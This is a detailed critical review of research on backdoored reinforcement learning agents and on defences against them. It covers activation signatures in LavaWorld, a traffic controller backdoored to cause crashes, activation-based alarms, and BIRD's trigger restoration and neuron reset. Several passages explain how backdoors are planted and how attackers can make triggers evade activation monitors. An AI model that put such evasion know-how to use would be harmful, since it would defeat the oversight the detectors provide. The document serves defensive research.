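The wider spread is the most consistent part of the signature, since it appears in all three groups. When the cross appears, the strongly affected neurons take many different values rather than a single new one. Some of these values overlap with those they take when the agent sees the goal.

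Part of this spread may come from variation in the scenes. The goal is always in the same corner, while Vyas counts more than ten spatial arrangements of the cross. The activation of a neuron that tracks the distance or direction of nearby lava would therefore vary more during the trigger steps. Plotting each arrangement separately would show how much of the spread remains when the cross is always in the same place.

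Neither ReLU nor tanh, another common nonlinear function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, could produce all of the recorded values, so the recordings probably contain w·x + b, the value before the nonlinear function. If so, the heatmap overstates how much of the difference reaches the next layer. With tanh, a rise from 3 to 30 changes the neuron's output only from 0.995 to 1. With ReLU, a fall from 0 to −30 doesn't change the output, so neuron 26 would pass on almost no information about the cross.

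### What the significance test adds

Vyas and colleagues applied the Mann-Whitney U test to each neuron and counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.05. In the 2024 paper, they treat the result as confirmation that the activations differ. The thesis prints an asterisk on each significant neuron in the heatmap, and there are about 243 asterisks for 256 neurons, against the 13 or so expected by chance. (By coincidence, 13 is also the number that did not pass.)

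Chance alone therefore cannot explain the result, but with this many samples a neuron needs only a tiny difference to pass. Suppose there are n trigger samples and m goal samples, all independent. If both come from the same distribution, U divided by the number of pairs is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

√( (n + m + 1) / (12nm) )

For 3,219 and 3,682 samples, the score's standard deviation is 0.0070. A neuron is significant if its score lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5, which means above 0.514 or below 0.486. A score of 0.514 means that the neuron's activation is higher on a random trigger step than on a random goal step 51.4 per cent of the time, instead of 50. If the activations are normally distributed, that is a shift of about a twentieth of their standard deviation.

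In the thesis, Vyas acknowledges that nearly every neuron passes the test and suggests that this is because the sample is large and the test is sensitive to small effects. The asterisks are therefore little help in choosing which neurons to examine. The U scores would be more useful because they would distinguish neurons scoring 0.52 from those scoring 0.95, but neither account reports them.

The samples are also not independent, because each episode contributed between three and four steps on average. In the worst case, if all the steps in an episode gave the same activation, there would be only 1,000 independent samples on each side, and the score's real standard deviation would be 0.0129. A test that assumed 0.0070 would then wrongly flag about 29 per cent of unaffected neurons, or 74 of the 256. That is far more than 13 but far fewer than 243, so most of the differences would remain after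 this correction. Using only the first step in each episode at which the goal or the cross comes into view would avoid the problem.

The test can also miss neurons that respond to the trigger. Suppose a neuron's activations are −1, 0 and 1 with the goal in view and −10, 0 and 10 with the trigger in view. The trigger value is higher in four of the nine pairs and tied in one, which gives a score of 0.5. The test finds no difference, although the trigger has made the neuron's activations ten times as spread out. Since a wider spread is the main feature of these recordings, some of the 13 neurons without an asterisk may respond too. Neuron 52 may be one of them, because its medians are similar in the two conditions but its values reach about 8. Comparing the variances, or the most extreme 1 per cent of values, would detect this kind of response.

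All the samples come from one backdoored agent in one environment. The thesis gives a single random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of its training episodes. Recording more episodes would measure this agent's activations more precisely, but would not show whether a second agent with the same backdoor also has a few strongly affected neurons.

### A cross is not a goal

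This agent's activations differ between steps with the cross in view and steps with the goal in view, but it is harder to tell how much of the difference is related to the backdoor.

The two kinds of step differ in several other ways. Any agent that can do the task must distinguish the green goal square from intersecting lines of lava, so some neurons should respond differently to them even in an agent without a backdoor. The agent's position also differs, because the goal is in the far corner and usually comes into view late in the route. Its next actions differ too. As it approaches the cross, it faces lava at close range, which it normally avoids. A neuron that responds to lava directly ahead would be much more active on trigger steps, whatever shape the lava forms.

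Comparing the trigger with the goal can also hide neurons that contribute to the backdoor. During training, the backdoored agent earned the same +1 reward for entering the lava near a cross as for reaching the goal. The network could have learned to treat the cross as a second goal and reuse the neurons that normally steer the agent towards the green square. Such neurons would be active in both conditions, so subtracting one average from the other would cancel most of their response. They would appear pale on the heatmap even though they help steer the agent into the lava. Steps with neither a cross nor the goal in view would have been a useful third condition.

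Steps with both the goal and the cross in view could also have helped, because they differ from goal-only steps only by adding the cross. But the team put them in the trigger group, so the published averages do not separate them from steps with the cross alone.

Vyas and colleagues trained a benign agent and report its success rate, but they do not report the obvious control of showing it the cross and recording its neurons. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a post on the blog Bentham's Gaze, describes examining 1,000 benign and 1,000 backdoor episodes with the "compromised model". The thesis also takes its averages from the backdoored agent alone. "Benign" in these comparisons therefore refers to the episodes, and the same network produced both sets of recordings. If the benign agent produced a similar heatmap, the differences would mostly reflect how an agent represents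 lava and goals, whereas a nearly blank heatmap would make the case for a backdoor signature much stronger.

The recordings also don't establish whether the backdoor sits in a small set of neurons. The asterisks mark a difference across nearly the whole layer, but the heatmap shows it concentrated in a minority of neurons. Vyas and colleagues do not say how many neurons count as strongly affected, and they selected the four they plot as examples. A useful summary would rank the neurons by the size of their standardised difference and report the top ten's share of the total.

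The recordings also do not show which neurons cause the malicious action. In the thesis, Vyas infers from the distributions that the strongly affected neurons change the action probabilities when the trigger appears. That may be true, but a neuron's effect on the action depends on its outgoing weights, which the thesis does not report for this agent, and the experiment did not ablate any neurons. Neurons 26, 168, 170 and 217 are trigger-responsive, at least by comparison with the goal, but they have not yet been shown to be backdoor neurons. A response is enough to detect the trigger, and Vyas and colleagues went on to build a detector from the activations of clean episodes.

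### A traffic controller whose activations did not stand out

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, had earlier recorded the activations of a very different backdoored policy and found no visible signature. Their policy controls the acceleration of one automated car among 21 vehicles on a circular road 230 metres long. Human drivers on such a road tend to create waves of braking and accelerating even without an accident or obstacle. The automated car learns to smooth out these waves.

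The trigger is a particular combination of speeds and distance. In one attack, the car travels at about 4.0 metres per second, the car in front at about 2.0, and the gap between them is about 2.4 metres. The backdoored controller then accelerates and hits the car in front, whose driver can claim on the insurance. A second attack makes the controller brake sharply under a different combination, which brings the traffic waves back. The attackers inserted the backdoor by retraining a clean controller on 80,000 ordinary samples and 800 triggered ones. The insurance attack caused a crash in all 20 simulated traffic systems tested. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller's average reward was 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean controller.

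The controller's policy network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and Wang and colleagues recorded the activations of the second, which feeds directly into the action. They reduced these activations to a few independent components and divided the samples into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. Most of the triggered samples should have ended up in their own cluster if the trigger had a distinctive signature, but they did not. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when samples lie close to their own cluster and far from the other, was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data, so two clusters fitted both sets about equally well.

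The team also tried a method called spectral signatures, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and scores each sample by how far it lies along that direction. They applied it separately to samples in which the car accelerates and samples in which it brakes. In both groups, the triggered samples' scores fell within the range of the genuine samples' scores.

These results do not necessarily contradict the LavaWorld recordings, because the two studies used different methods. Vyas and colleagues knew which steps contained the trigger and looked for neurons that differed on those steps. Wang and colleagues used methods that look for a separate group of samples without using labels for the triggered ones, and such methods can easily miss a small group. If the 800 triggered samples are mixed with the 80,000 genuine ones, they make up only 1 per cent of the data, and k-means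 will usually split the data along some larger division, such as accelerating and braking. The silhouette score is an average over all samples, so if the two clusters stayed the same, giving every triggered sample a perfect score of 1 would raise the average by less than 0.003. The test could therefore fail even if several neurons responded strongly to the trigger.

The activations in the recorded layer must carry some information about the trigger, because that layer determines the action. If the controller accelerates on triggered readings but brakes on similar readings without the trigger, the layer's activations must differ between the two cases. The activations on triggered readings can still look normal for a car that is accelerating. The earlier layer could recognise the trigger and then put the last hidden layer into one of its ordinary accelerating states, in which case no neuron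 in the last hidden layer would respond only to the trigger.

The traffic study's comparison was fairer in one respect, because its spectral test separated accelerating samples from braking ones and so compared triggered steps with ordinary steps that lead to the same type of action. The LavaWorld comparison had no such restriction, so part of its signature may reflect the difference between heading for lava and heading for the goal. The choice of trigger also affects the activations. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose speeds and distances close to those in ordinary traffic, which will naturally produce similar activations, whereas a cross of lava changes several squares of the view at once.

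When Wang and colleagues showed the trigger to the clean controller, it braked at 2.98 metres per second squared and avoided the collision. The backdoored controller accelerated at 0.78 metres per second squared and crashed, which establishes that the backdoor caused the crash. This comparison concerns only behaviour, as does the requirement that Kiourti and colleagues set for clean policies. The study does not compare the two controllers' activations in the same way.

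### The matched-state control

To find out what the LavaWorld differences mean, an experimenter would need a clean agent, a backdoored agent, and pairs of observations that differ only in whether the lava forms a cross. Such pairs are easy to produce because LavaWorld lets the experimenter choose the positions of the river, the gap and the extra line. The experimenter would save a view in which the extra line lies apart from the river, then make a copy in which the line crosses the river. The agent's position, the goal and the gap would stay the same, and the amount of lava would hardly change. Both networks would then process both views without either agent taking a step.

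For a view s without the cross and its copy s′ with it, the response of neuron i is

rᵢ = average over pairs of [ hᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s) ]

The possible explanations of the LavaWorld recordings predict different responses:

| Explanation | Clean agent's response to the cross | Backdoored agent's response to the cross |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings mostly reflect lava as opposed to the goal | small | small |
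| Any agent reacts strongly to this unusual arrangement of lava | large | large |
| The backdoor created the response | small | large |

A neuron's response may also come partly from backdoor training and partly from the agent's ordinary processing of lava. If the response is 12 in the backdoored agent and 3 in the clean one, backdoor training would account for 9 and ordinary processing for the remaining 3.

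This subtraction works only if the neurons in the two networks correspond. If the networks start from different random weights, neuron 26 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 26 in the other. The experimenter could instead train two copies of one clean network for the same number of steps, one with the altered rewards and one without. Many neurons would probably keep their roles, though the experimenter would have to check. Alternatively, the experimenter could compare whole layers, for example by counting how many neurons in each network respond by more than three of their own standard deviations.

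The test would be stricter if it included pairs with a near miss, where the extra line touches the river or runs alongside it without forming the trigger. A neuron that responds equally to the cross and to the near misses detects lava close to other lava. A neuron is a much better candidate for the backdoor if it responds only when the backdoored agent also changes its action.

The experimenter would also have to take only one pair from each episode, so that the pairs are roughly independent. To correct for running 256 tests, they can randomly swap the labels "cross" and "no cross" within pairs, record the largest standardised response in the layer, and repeat this a few thousand times. A neuron counts as responsive only if its real standardised response exceeds the maximum in at least 95 per cent of these shuffles. If the cross has no effect, the chance of any false positive in the layer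 is then about 5 per cent. The procedure would need repeating on several clean and several backdoored agents with different seeds, because a conclusion about backdoored policies depends more on the number of agents than on the number of steps.

The same design suits the traffic controller, whose observations are just a few numbers. The experimenter could start from a reading that activates the backdoor and gradually raise the speed of the car in front until the controller brakes again. The readings just before and after that switch would be almost identical, so ordinary differences in traffic could explain very little of any large change in the activations. Running both readings through the clean controller would show how much the activations change without a backdoor.

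## Whether clean activations are enough to raise an alarm

The LavaWorld comparison depended on knowing that the cross was the trigger. A defender usually doesn't know the trigger, but can still run the policy in a clean copy of the environment and record its neurons' activations. Vyas and colleagues built an alarm that needs only these clean recordings. It goes off when too many neurons have activations that are rare in clean episodes.

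### Counting neurons outside their usual range

The defender runs the policy for 10,000 clean episodes and records each neuron's activations. A low and a high quantile of these values set the limits of the neuron's usual range. With limits at 2 and 98 per cent, 2 per cent of the neuron's clean readings fall below the range and 2 per cent above it. Once the policy is in use, the detector counts the activations that fall outside their ranges and flags the episode if the count passes a threshold.

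The count doesn't depend on how far outside its range a neuron is. If the usual range is −3 to 2, readings of −4 and −40 both add one. Readings below the range count as much as readings above it, so the detector can also register a neuron that the trigger suppresses. If a neuron's output was zero in every clean recording, any nonzero output adds to the count, so a backdoor neuron that is inactive on clean inputs would be counted whenever it activates.

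Vyas and colleagues paired three low quantiles (0.5, 1 and 2 per cent) with three high ones (98, 99 and 99.5 per cent) and tested all nine pairs at every threshold from 1 to 80. The best setting used the 2 and 98 per cent quantiles. It flagged 92 per cent of triggered episodes and 3 per cent of clean ones, with an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of triggered episodes that are flagged with the share of flagged episodes that are triggered, and its maximum is 1.

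They also report the AUC, the probability that a random triggered episode gets a higher count than a random clean one. It summarises performance across all thresholds. The 2024 paper gives the best AUC as 0.96 in one place and 0.98 in another, but Vyas's thesis lists the value for each pair:

| Limits of the usual range | Clean readings outside it | Average count per clean step, 64 neurons | Average count per clean step, 256 neurons | AUC |
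|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 99.5% | 1% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.5% and 99% | 1.5% | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.5% and 98% | 2.5% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| 1% and 99.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.98 |
| 1% and 99% | 2% | 1.3 | 5.1 | 0.97 |
| 1% and 98% | 3% | 1.9 | 7.7 | 0.97 |
| 2% and 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| 2% and 99% | 3% | 1.9 | 7.7 | 0.97 |
| 2% and 98% | 4% | 2.6 | 10.2 | 0.96 |

The AUCs of the nine quantile pairs range only from 0.96 to 0.98, so the choice of quantiles seems to matter little. The pair with the best F1 score has the lowest AUC, which can happen because F1 depends on a single threshold.

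### 64 neurons or 256

By definition, a neuron falls outside its 2 to 98 per cent quantile range on 4 per cent of clean readings, so the average counts in the table are about 2.6 such readings per step for 64 neurons and about 10 for 256. A useful threshold has to be higher than this average, so it depends on the number of neurons, but the published accounts are internally inconsistent about that number. Vyas and colleagues write that their classifiers use 64 neurons, but they discuss the maximum threshold of 80 in relation to a network of 256. The thesis mentions "64 selected neurons" and then applies the threshold to all 256. The model's name in the Alan Turing Institute's code gives the size of the network but not how many neurons the detector reads.

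The thresholds, which go up to 80, are another clue to how many neurons the detector monitors and whether it counts them at each step or over the whole episode. The thesis defines the threshold as a number of neurons, so a detector with 64 neurons could never reach a threshold of 65 or more. With 256 neurons, thresholds up to 80 make sense if the detector counts each step separately. They would be too low for a total over the episode, because 256 neurons would produce about 154 out-of-range readings in 15 clean steps. A total over the episode would also fit these thresholds if the detector had 64 neurons, which would produce about 38 such readings. The thesis's definition favours 256 neurons counted step by step, but it doesn't rule out 64 neurons counted over the episode.

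If the team did select 64 neurons, how it chose them matters. Vyas recommends building detectors from the neurons whose activations differ most between trigger and goal steps, but finding those neurons requires the trigger, so a detector built that way would need more than clean data.

Choosing the best of 720 settings also requires triggered episodes, because F1 cannot be calculated without them. Neither account mentions using separate episodes to choose and test the setting, so the reported result may be somewhat optimistic. *Can We Defend Against the Unknown?*, a study of monitors for neural networks, points out that researchers mostly evaluate monitors with measures that need no threshold, such as AUC, although a monitor in use must have one. Here, a defender could set the threshold from clean episodes by raising it until only 3 per cent of them set off the alarm, which makes the optimism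 less worrying. Vyas warns, however, that the best settings will vary between environments.

The length of the episode also affects the threshold. If the 256 neurons varied independently, the count on a clean step would have a standard deviation of

√(256 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 3.1

A threshold of 16 would then flag about 3 per cent of clean steps. If the steps were also independent, a 15-step episode would have about a 37 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of about 20 would keep that chance near 3 per cent.

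Real neurons in a layer share their inputs, so one unusual view can push many of them out of range together. If whether a neuron is out of range has a correlation of 0.1 between any two neurons, the count still averages 10, but its standard deviation rises from 3.1 to about 16. The detector then needs a much higher threshold to avoid false alarms, which may be why the team tried values as high as 80.

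### How many alarms would be real

A false alarm rate of 3 per cent sounds low, but the share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the trigger appears. If b is the share of episodes with a trigger, then

share of alarms that are real = 0.92b / (0.92b + 0.03(1 − b))

Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger. In 1,000 episodes, the detector will on average raise 0.92 real alarms and 30 false ones, so only about 3 per cent of its alarms are real. That share rises to 24 per cent if one episode in 100 contains the trigger, and to 97 per cent if half do.

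The published F1 score applies to something close to the last of these cases. A detection rate of 92 per cent and a false alarm rate of 3 per cent give an F1 of 0.94 only if the test included no more than about two clean episodes for each triggered one. If one episode in 1,000 were triggered, the same detector would have an F1 of about 0.06. For half of its alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent while its detection rate stayed the same.

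Whether 30 false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. The post on Bentham's Gaze suggests that a self-driving car could hand control to its driver. With a 3 per cent false alarm rate, a car that makes four trips a day would do this needlessly about once every eight days. False alarms matter less if another system can take over. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) describes a system that switches between a reinforcement learning controller and a second controller based on a measure of novelty.

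### Unusual is not the same as malicious

The detector measures how unusual the activations are compared with those from 10,000 clean episodes. A trigger can make them unusual, but so can a harmless situation that those episodes didn't include. Vyas and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent on clean episodes from the same environment, but they report no test with harmless but unfamiliar situations. The rate could be much higher in a changed environment.

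One way to test whether the alarm reacts to novelty would have been to pick a harmless arrangement in LavaWorld, such as the extra line of lava lying against a wall, and leave every episode containing it out of the 10,000. If the alarm then went off whenever that arrangement appeared, it would be reacting to novelty. The cross was also absent from the clean recordings, so novelty could explain the alarm it raises too.

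The existing data might also show what sets off the false alarms. The backdoored agent failed to reach the goal in about 5 per cent of clean episodes. If the false alarms occurred mostly in those episodes, the detector may be responding to signs that the agent is in trouble, such as nearby lava. Such a detector would be useful, but it could miss a backdoor whose malicious action looks routine.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar alarm without backdoors in mind. They recorded the last hidden layer of PPO agents playing Atari games and grouped the recordings by the action the agent took. For a new observation s, with activations f(s), their alarm computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group:

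M(s) = min over actions c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average activation for action c, and Σ_c describes how the neurons vary, both separately and together. The alarm goes off when M(s) exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues used it to detect random noise, small changes computed to make the agent choose its worst action, and screens from other games. The alarm does not distinguish malicious inputs from harmless but unusual ones, such as a screen from another game.

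The Mahalanobis distance can detect some combinations that the quantile count misses. For example, two neurons with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 usually rise and fall together. If both activations are 1.5, M is about 2.4, which is ordinary. If one is 1.5 and the other is −1.5, M is 45. The quantile detector would count neither activation, because both are inside the 2 to 98 per cent range, which is about −2.05 to 2.05 for a bell-shaped distribution.

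Grouping by action could also hide a backdoor. The traffic controller's triggered activations, which resembled those of normal acceleration, might lie close to the average for acceleration and get a low distance. (A version for that controller would need ranges of acceleration in place of separate actions.)

Another difficulty is that an in-distribution trigger may occur by chance in the defender's supposedly clean recordings. The quantile method tolerates a little of this contamination. If a neuron's activation is always higher with the trigger than without it, the 98 per cent limit stays within the neuron's clean values as long as the trigger is present in fewer than 2 per cent of the recorded steps. Zhang and colleagues address contaminated recordings by estimating the average and the variation from the most tightly grouped subset of the data.

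Other activation monitors work on the same principle. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes monitors that store only whether each ReLU neuron is on or off, and flag patterns that differ from those recorded during training. Novelty alarms can also work without activations. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for novelty detectors in reinforcement learning, includes a detector that applies the Mahalanobis distance directly to states and transitions. Vyas and colleagues do not report running this sort of detector in LavaWorld, so it is unclear how much their alarm gains from using activations.

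### An alarm without a known backdoor neuron

The detector counts a neuron that merely responds to the trigger the same as a backdoor neuron, so the alarm can work well even if the defender never identifies a backdoor neuron.

Counting out-of-range neurons can work even when no single neuron is a good detector. Suppose the trigger raises each neuron's chance of being out of range from 4 to 12 per cent. Each neuron stays in range on 88 per cent of triggered steps, but the average count among 256 neurons rises from 10 to 31. If the neurons vary independently, a threshold of 20 would catch about 98 per cent of triggered steps and flag only 0.17 per cent of clean ones.

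A small group of strongly affected neurons can produce a similar result. If the trigger always pushed eight of the 256 neurons out of range and left the others unaffected, the AUC for single steps would be about 0.96, again assuming independence. With four such neurons, it would be about 0.81. The published results could therefore come from either a strong response in about eight neurons or a weak response across the whole layer. The LavaWorld recordings show some of both, with large differences in a few neurons and a slightly wider spread in many others.

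Repeating the test with the most strongly affected neurons left out of the count, a few at a time, would help to separate these possibilities. If detection collapsed once the first eight were left out, that would show that the alarm depends on a small group. The test would still not show which neurons cause the agent to walk into the lava, because leaving a neuron out of the count does not change the policy.

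### Following activations over time

The quantile detector does not use the order in which activations occur. Vyas suggests modelling their sequence as future work, and the post on Bentham's Gaze proposes using sequences to detect triggers that extend over several observations. An earlier paper, *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019), presents a backdoored LSTM agent whose malicious behaviour continued after the trigger had gone. It mentions monitoring a policy's internal states online but argues that detection should ideally happen before deployment.

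An alarm is useful only if it goes off before the damage. In the LavaWorld recordings, the cross was in view for an average of 3.2 steps per triggered episode. The published results count whole episodes and do not give the delay between the appearance of the cross and the alarm. Waiting for several suspicious steps in a row can reduce false alarms, and Yu and colleagues do this with a detector that monitors action probabilities. In LavaWorld, a three-step wait would use up almost all the time the cross is typically in view.

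*TMT* (2026) tests an alarm for vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so the results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The alarm takes the previous step into account and has two parts, both trained on runs without a trigger. The paper is also one of the few to test how an alarm responds to new but harmless conditions.

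One part examines the activations that enter the main body of the network, given the average of those from the previous step. During training, it receives clean activations X mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise minus X. When it later receives familiar activations without added noise, it should output roughly −X, because the noise averages zero. The score is the average squared size of what remains after adding this output to X:

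score = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (N × d)

Here f is the trained predictor, 0 means no noise was added, c is the average from the previous step, and N × d is the number of values in X. A large score means the activations are unfamiliar. The other part predicts how activations change from one layer to the next, and its score is the prediction error.

For the first part, the threshold is the 99 per cent quantile of the highest score in each clean run, plus a margin. Using the highest score per run allows for the extra chances of a false alarm in a long run. The experimenters trained the detector on three tasks from a set of ten and tested it on the rest, using policies with three different backdoors:

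| Trigger | Malicious behaviour | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | The robot fails its task | 100% | 0.57% |
| Physical box | The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
| The word "carefully" together with a red dot | The robot opens its gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

Encouragingly, unfamiliar tasks did not overwhelm the alarm, but its performance varied considerably between backdoors. If one run in 1,000 contained the trigger, about 15 per cent of the alarms would be real for the patch and about 1 per cent for the box. False alarms are still possible despite the zero in the last row. With none in 250 clean runs, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent. *TMT* also reports that existing novelty detectors had difficulty distinguishing new tasks from triggers, as we would expect of an alarm that measures only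 unusualness.

This detector does not rely entirely on clean activations once it is in use. Its second part monitors a single pair of neighbouring layers, which the detector chooses only after the first part has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task and further checks of its scores have confirmed it. For the box and gripper backdoors, the second part detected more triggered runs on unfamiliar tasks than the first part did.

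Attackers who know about such a monitor can weaken it by training the policy to keep its triggered activations close to its clean ones. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) provides ordinary reinforcement learning agents backdoored with in-distribution triggers in four environments. An experimenter could use these agents to test whether the quantile detector works outside LavaWorld, and could measure false alarms by adding harmless changes to each environment.

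## What happens when suspected neurons are reset

To find out which neurons cause the malicious action, an experimenter has to change some and see how the policy behaves. In BIRD, the main experiment of this kind in reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues reset 10 to 30 highly active neurons in each backdoored policy. Afterwards the real trigger did little harm, but they also retrained the whole network, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of neurons mattered.

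### Restoring a trigger from the critic

In BIRD, the defender has the actor, the critic and a clean copy of the environment, but does not know the trigger. The attacker's altered rewards should have inflated the critic's estimates for triggered observations, so BIRD searches for the change Δ to the observation that raises them most:

maximise over Δ: Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a | s + Δ) · Q(s + Δ, a)

Here ρ(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, π is the probability of action a, and Q is the critic's estimate of the total reward after that action. Many meaningless patterns would score well too, so the search favours changes that are small and smooth, as compact patches are. (The published formula adds these two penalties to the quantity it maximises, so their weights must be negative.)

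Chen and colleagues do not set the pixel changes directly. A network f controls a probability distribution for each pixel. The search samples changes from these distributions and gradually shifts them towards the changes that score well. The restored trigger is the average:

Δ = 2α / (2α + f(s)) − 1

where α is a fixed positive number. If f(s) is zero, the pixel stays as it is. Positive values of f(s) darken it, and negative values, down to −α, brighten it. Because f depends on the observation, the restored trigger can move from one screen to the next. The search uses the critic only to score the results. Following the critic's gradient could produce a pattern that raises the estimates without changing what the agent does.

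All of this depends on a critic that learned from the altered rewards. Yu and colleagues object that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also publish a backdoored actor with a clean critic. An attacker could also edit only the actor, as in the one-neuron-per-layer attack by Vyas and colleagues.

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) instead reconstructs the trigger from the agent's failures. It collects episodes from an environment where the trigger may appear and fits a model to identify the steps that contributed most to losing. It then hides as much of the observation as possible at those steps without changing the agent's action. The part that must stay visible is probably the trigger. Unlike BIRD, which requires an environment free of the trigger, *SHINE* requires episodes in which the attacker used it.

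### From the restored trigger to the neurons

Chen and colleagues retrained the policy with the restored trigger in view, using the environment's real rewards. The policy then played better when it saw the restored trigger, but the real trigger still worked unless the restored one was very similar to it. Adding random noise to the restored trigger during retraining did not solve this problem.

BIRD's choice of which neurons to reset is based on the idea that two different patterns that cause similar malicious actions might use some of the same neurons. In a test of this idea, there was a large overlap between the neurons with the highest activations under each trigger. BIRD therefore ranks all neurons by their activation under the restored trigger and resets the top L.

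Neurons that are highly active on every screen will be on both lists even if neither trigger affects them. An overlap of 15 is therefore weaker evidence of a shared pathway than it seems, even though two random lists of 20 neurons from a network of 512 would share fewer than one on average. The comparison requires a third list, of the neurons that are most active without any trigger. Only overlap among neurons not on that list would suggest that the two triggers share a pathway.

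BIRD's ranking is also biased towards neurons that are always highly active, the same bias that put neuron A first in the made-up layer of five. Ranking the whole network's neurons in a single list adds another bias, because a layer with generally large activations can fill the list.

Chen and colleagues chose L between 10 and 30 for each policy, based on how well the first few rounds of retraining went, and reset the selected neurons to zero. The main paper does not specify which of a neuron's weights are reset, which affects whether the neuron can be retrained. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant are all zero, its output is zero for every observation and standard software passes no training signal back through it, so the reset would permanently disable the neuron. If only the outgoing weights are zero, retraining can give the neuron a new role. In a convolutional layer, resetting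 one neuron's incoming weights resets a whole channel, the grid of activations that one filter produces.

### Retraining with a limit

After the reset, BIRD retrains the entire network with PPO. The restored trigger appears periodically, and the policy earns the environment's real rewards. The objective is

maximise η(π_new, Δ), subject to KL(π_new(s) ‖ π_old(s)) ≤ ε on clean observations

where η is the average total reward and π_old is the backdoored policy before the defence. The KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones:

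KL = Σₐ π_new(a | s) · ln( π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) )

If the old probabilities of three actions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, changing them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.03. Reversing them to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 gives 1.17. A small ε allows the first change but not the second. The limit applies only to clean observations, where the backdoored policy already plays well, so its response to the trigger can still change.

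Chen and colleagues justify the limit with an inequality:

|η(π_new) − η(π_old)| ≤ C · max over s of KL(π_new(s) ‖ π_old(s))

As printed, this formula cannot hold for every policy with a fixed C. Suppose the agent makes one choice, between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and picks each half the time. Raising the probability of the better action to 51 per cent increases the average reward by 0.01 and gives a divergence of 0.0002, so C must be at least 50. Raising it to only 50.1 per cent requires a C of 500, and smaller changes require even larger values. Replacing the divergence with its square root fixes the formula. A small enough divergence still keeps the reward close to its old value, so the practical conclusion holds, but the guarantee is weaker than the printed one.

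### How well the repaired policies played

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in nine main settings, with five backdoored policies in each and 1,000 games per policy. In the four Atari games, the backdoor came from the untargeted version of TrojDRL, which has no single target action. The next two settings are StarCraft battles using QMIX and COMA, which are methods for training teams of cooperating agents. The last three use the BACKDOORL attack in two-player contests. The table gives scores for the Atari games and winning rates for the rest.

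| Setting | No trigger, before defence | Trigger, before defence | Trigger, after fine-tuning on clean play | Trigger, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8.0 | 10.6 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 21 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 70.9% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% |
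| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% |
| Sumo Humans | 28.9% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% |
| Run To Goal Ants | 49.7% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% |

BIRD restored 76 to 98 per cent of the performance lost to the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning restored at most 7 per cent, which is not surprising because the trigger never appears in clean play. BIRD sometimes lowered performance when the trigger was absent, for example from 610 to 529 in Space Invaders.

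The repair also worked in Space Invaders when the attackers used a circular or triangular trigger, a larger patch, or more poisoned training steps. Average scores with the trigger in view ranged from 428 to 629 after the repair.

The policies recovered after BIRD, which combines a restored trigger, a reset and retraining. To isolate the effect of the reset, Chen and colleagues retrained the same backdoored policies with the restored trigger and the same KL limit, but without resetting any neurons. The COMA team won 6.7 per cent of triggered battles without the reset and 90.7 per cent with it. In You Shall Not Pass, the winning rate was 29.5 per cent without the reset and 46.7 per cent with it. Retraining alone thus recovered about 6 per cent of the lost performance with COMA and 36 per cent in You Shall Not Pass, while the full method recovered 97 and 83 per cent.

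The third comparison, in Qbert, is unusable as published because the paper lists a game score of 12,694 with the reset and a percentage, "0.0%±0.0%", without it. A score of zero would be worse than the 150 that the policy earned with no defence. The percentage might be a share of some other quantity, or a mistake. The evidence for the reset therefore comes from two settings with five policies each, although the COMA difference is far too large to be explained by variation between policies.

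### Does it matter which neurons are reset?

Resetting the suspected neurons clearly helped. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the removal of the shortcut from trigger to action. They may be right, but resetting neurons with no special connection to the backdoor could have produced the same results.

If BIRD reset every weight in the network and then retrained it to imitate the old policy on clean observations, the backdoor would be gone, because nothing in the retraining would teach the network to respond to the trigger. But its removal would not show where the backdoor had been. Resetting 30 very active neurons is a milder version of this. It may damage the network's responses to all kinds of input, and retraining with the KL limit and the rewards would then restore normal play but give the network no reason to relearn the attacker's behaviour.

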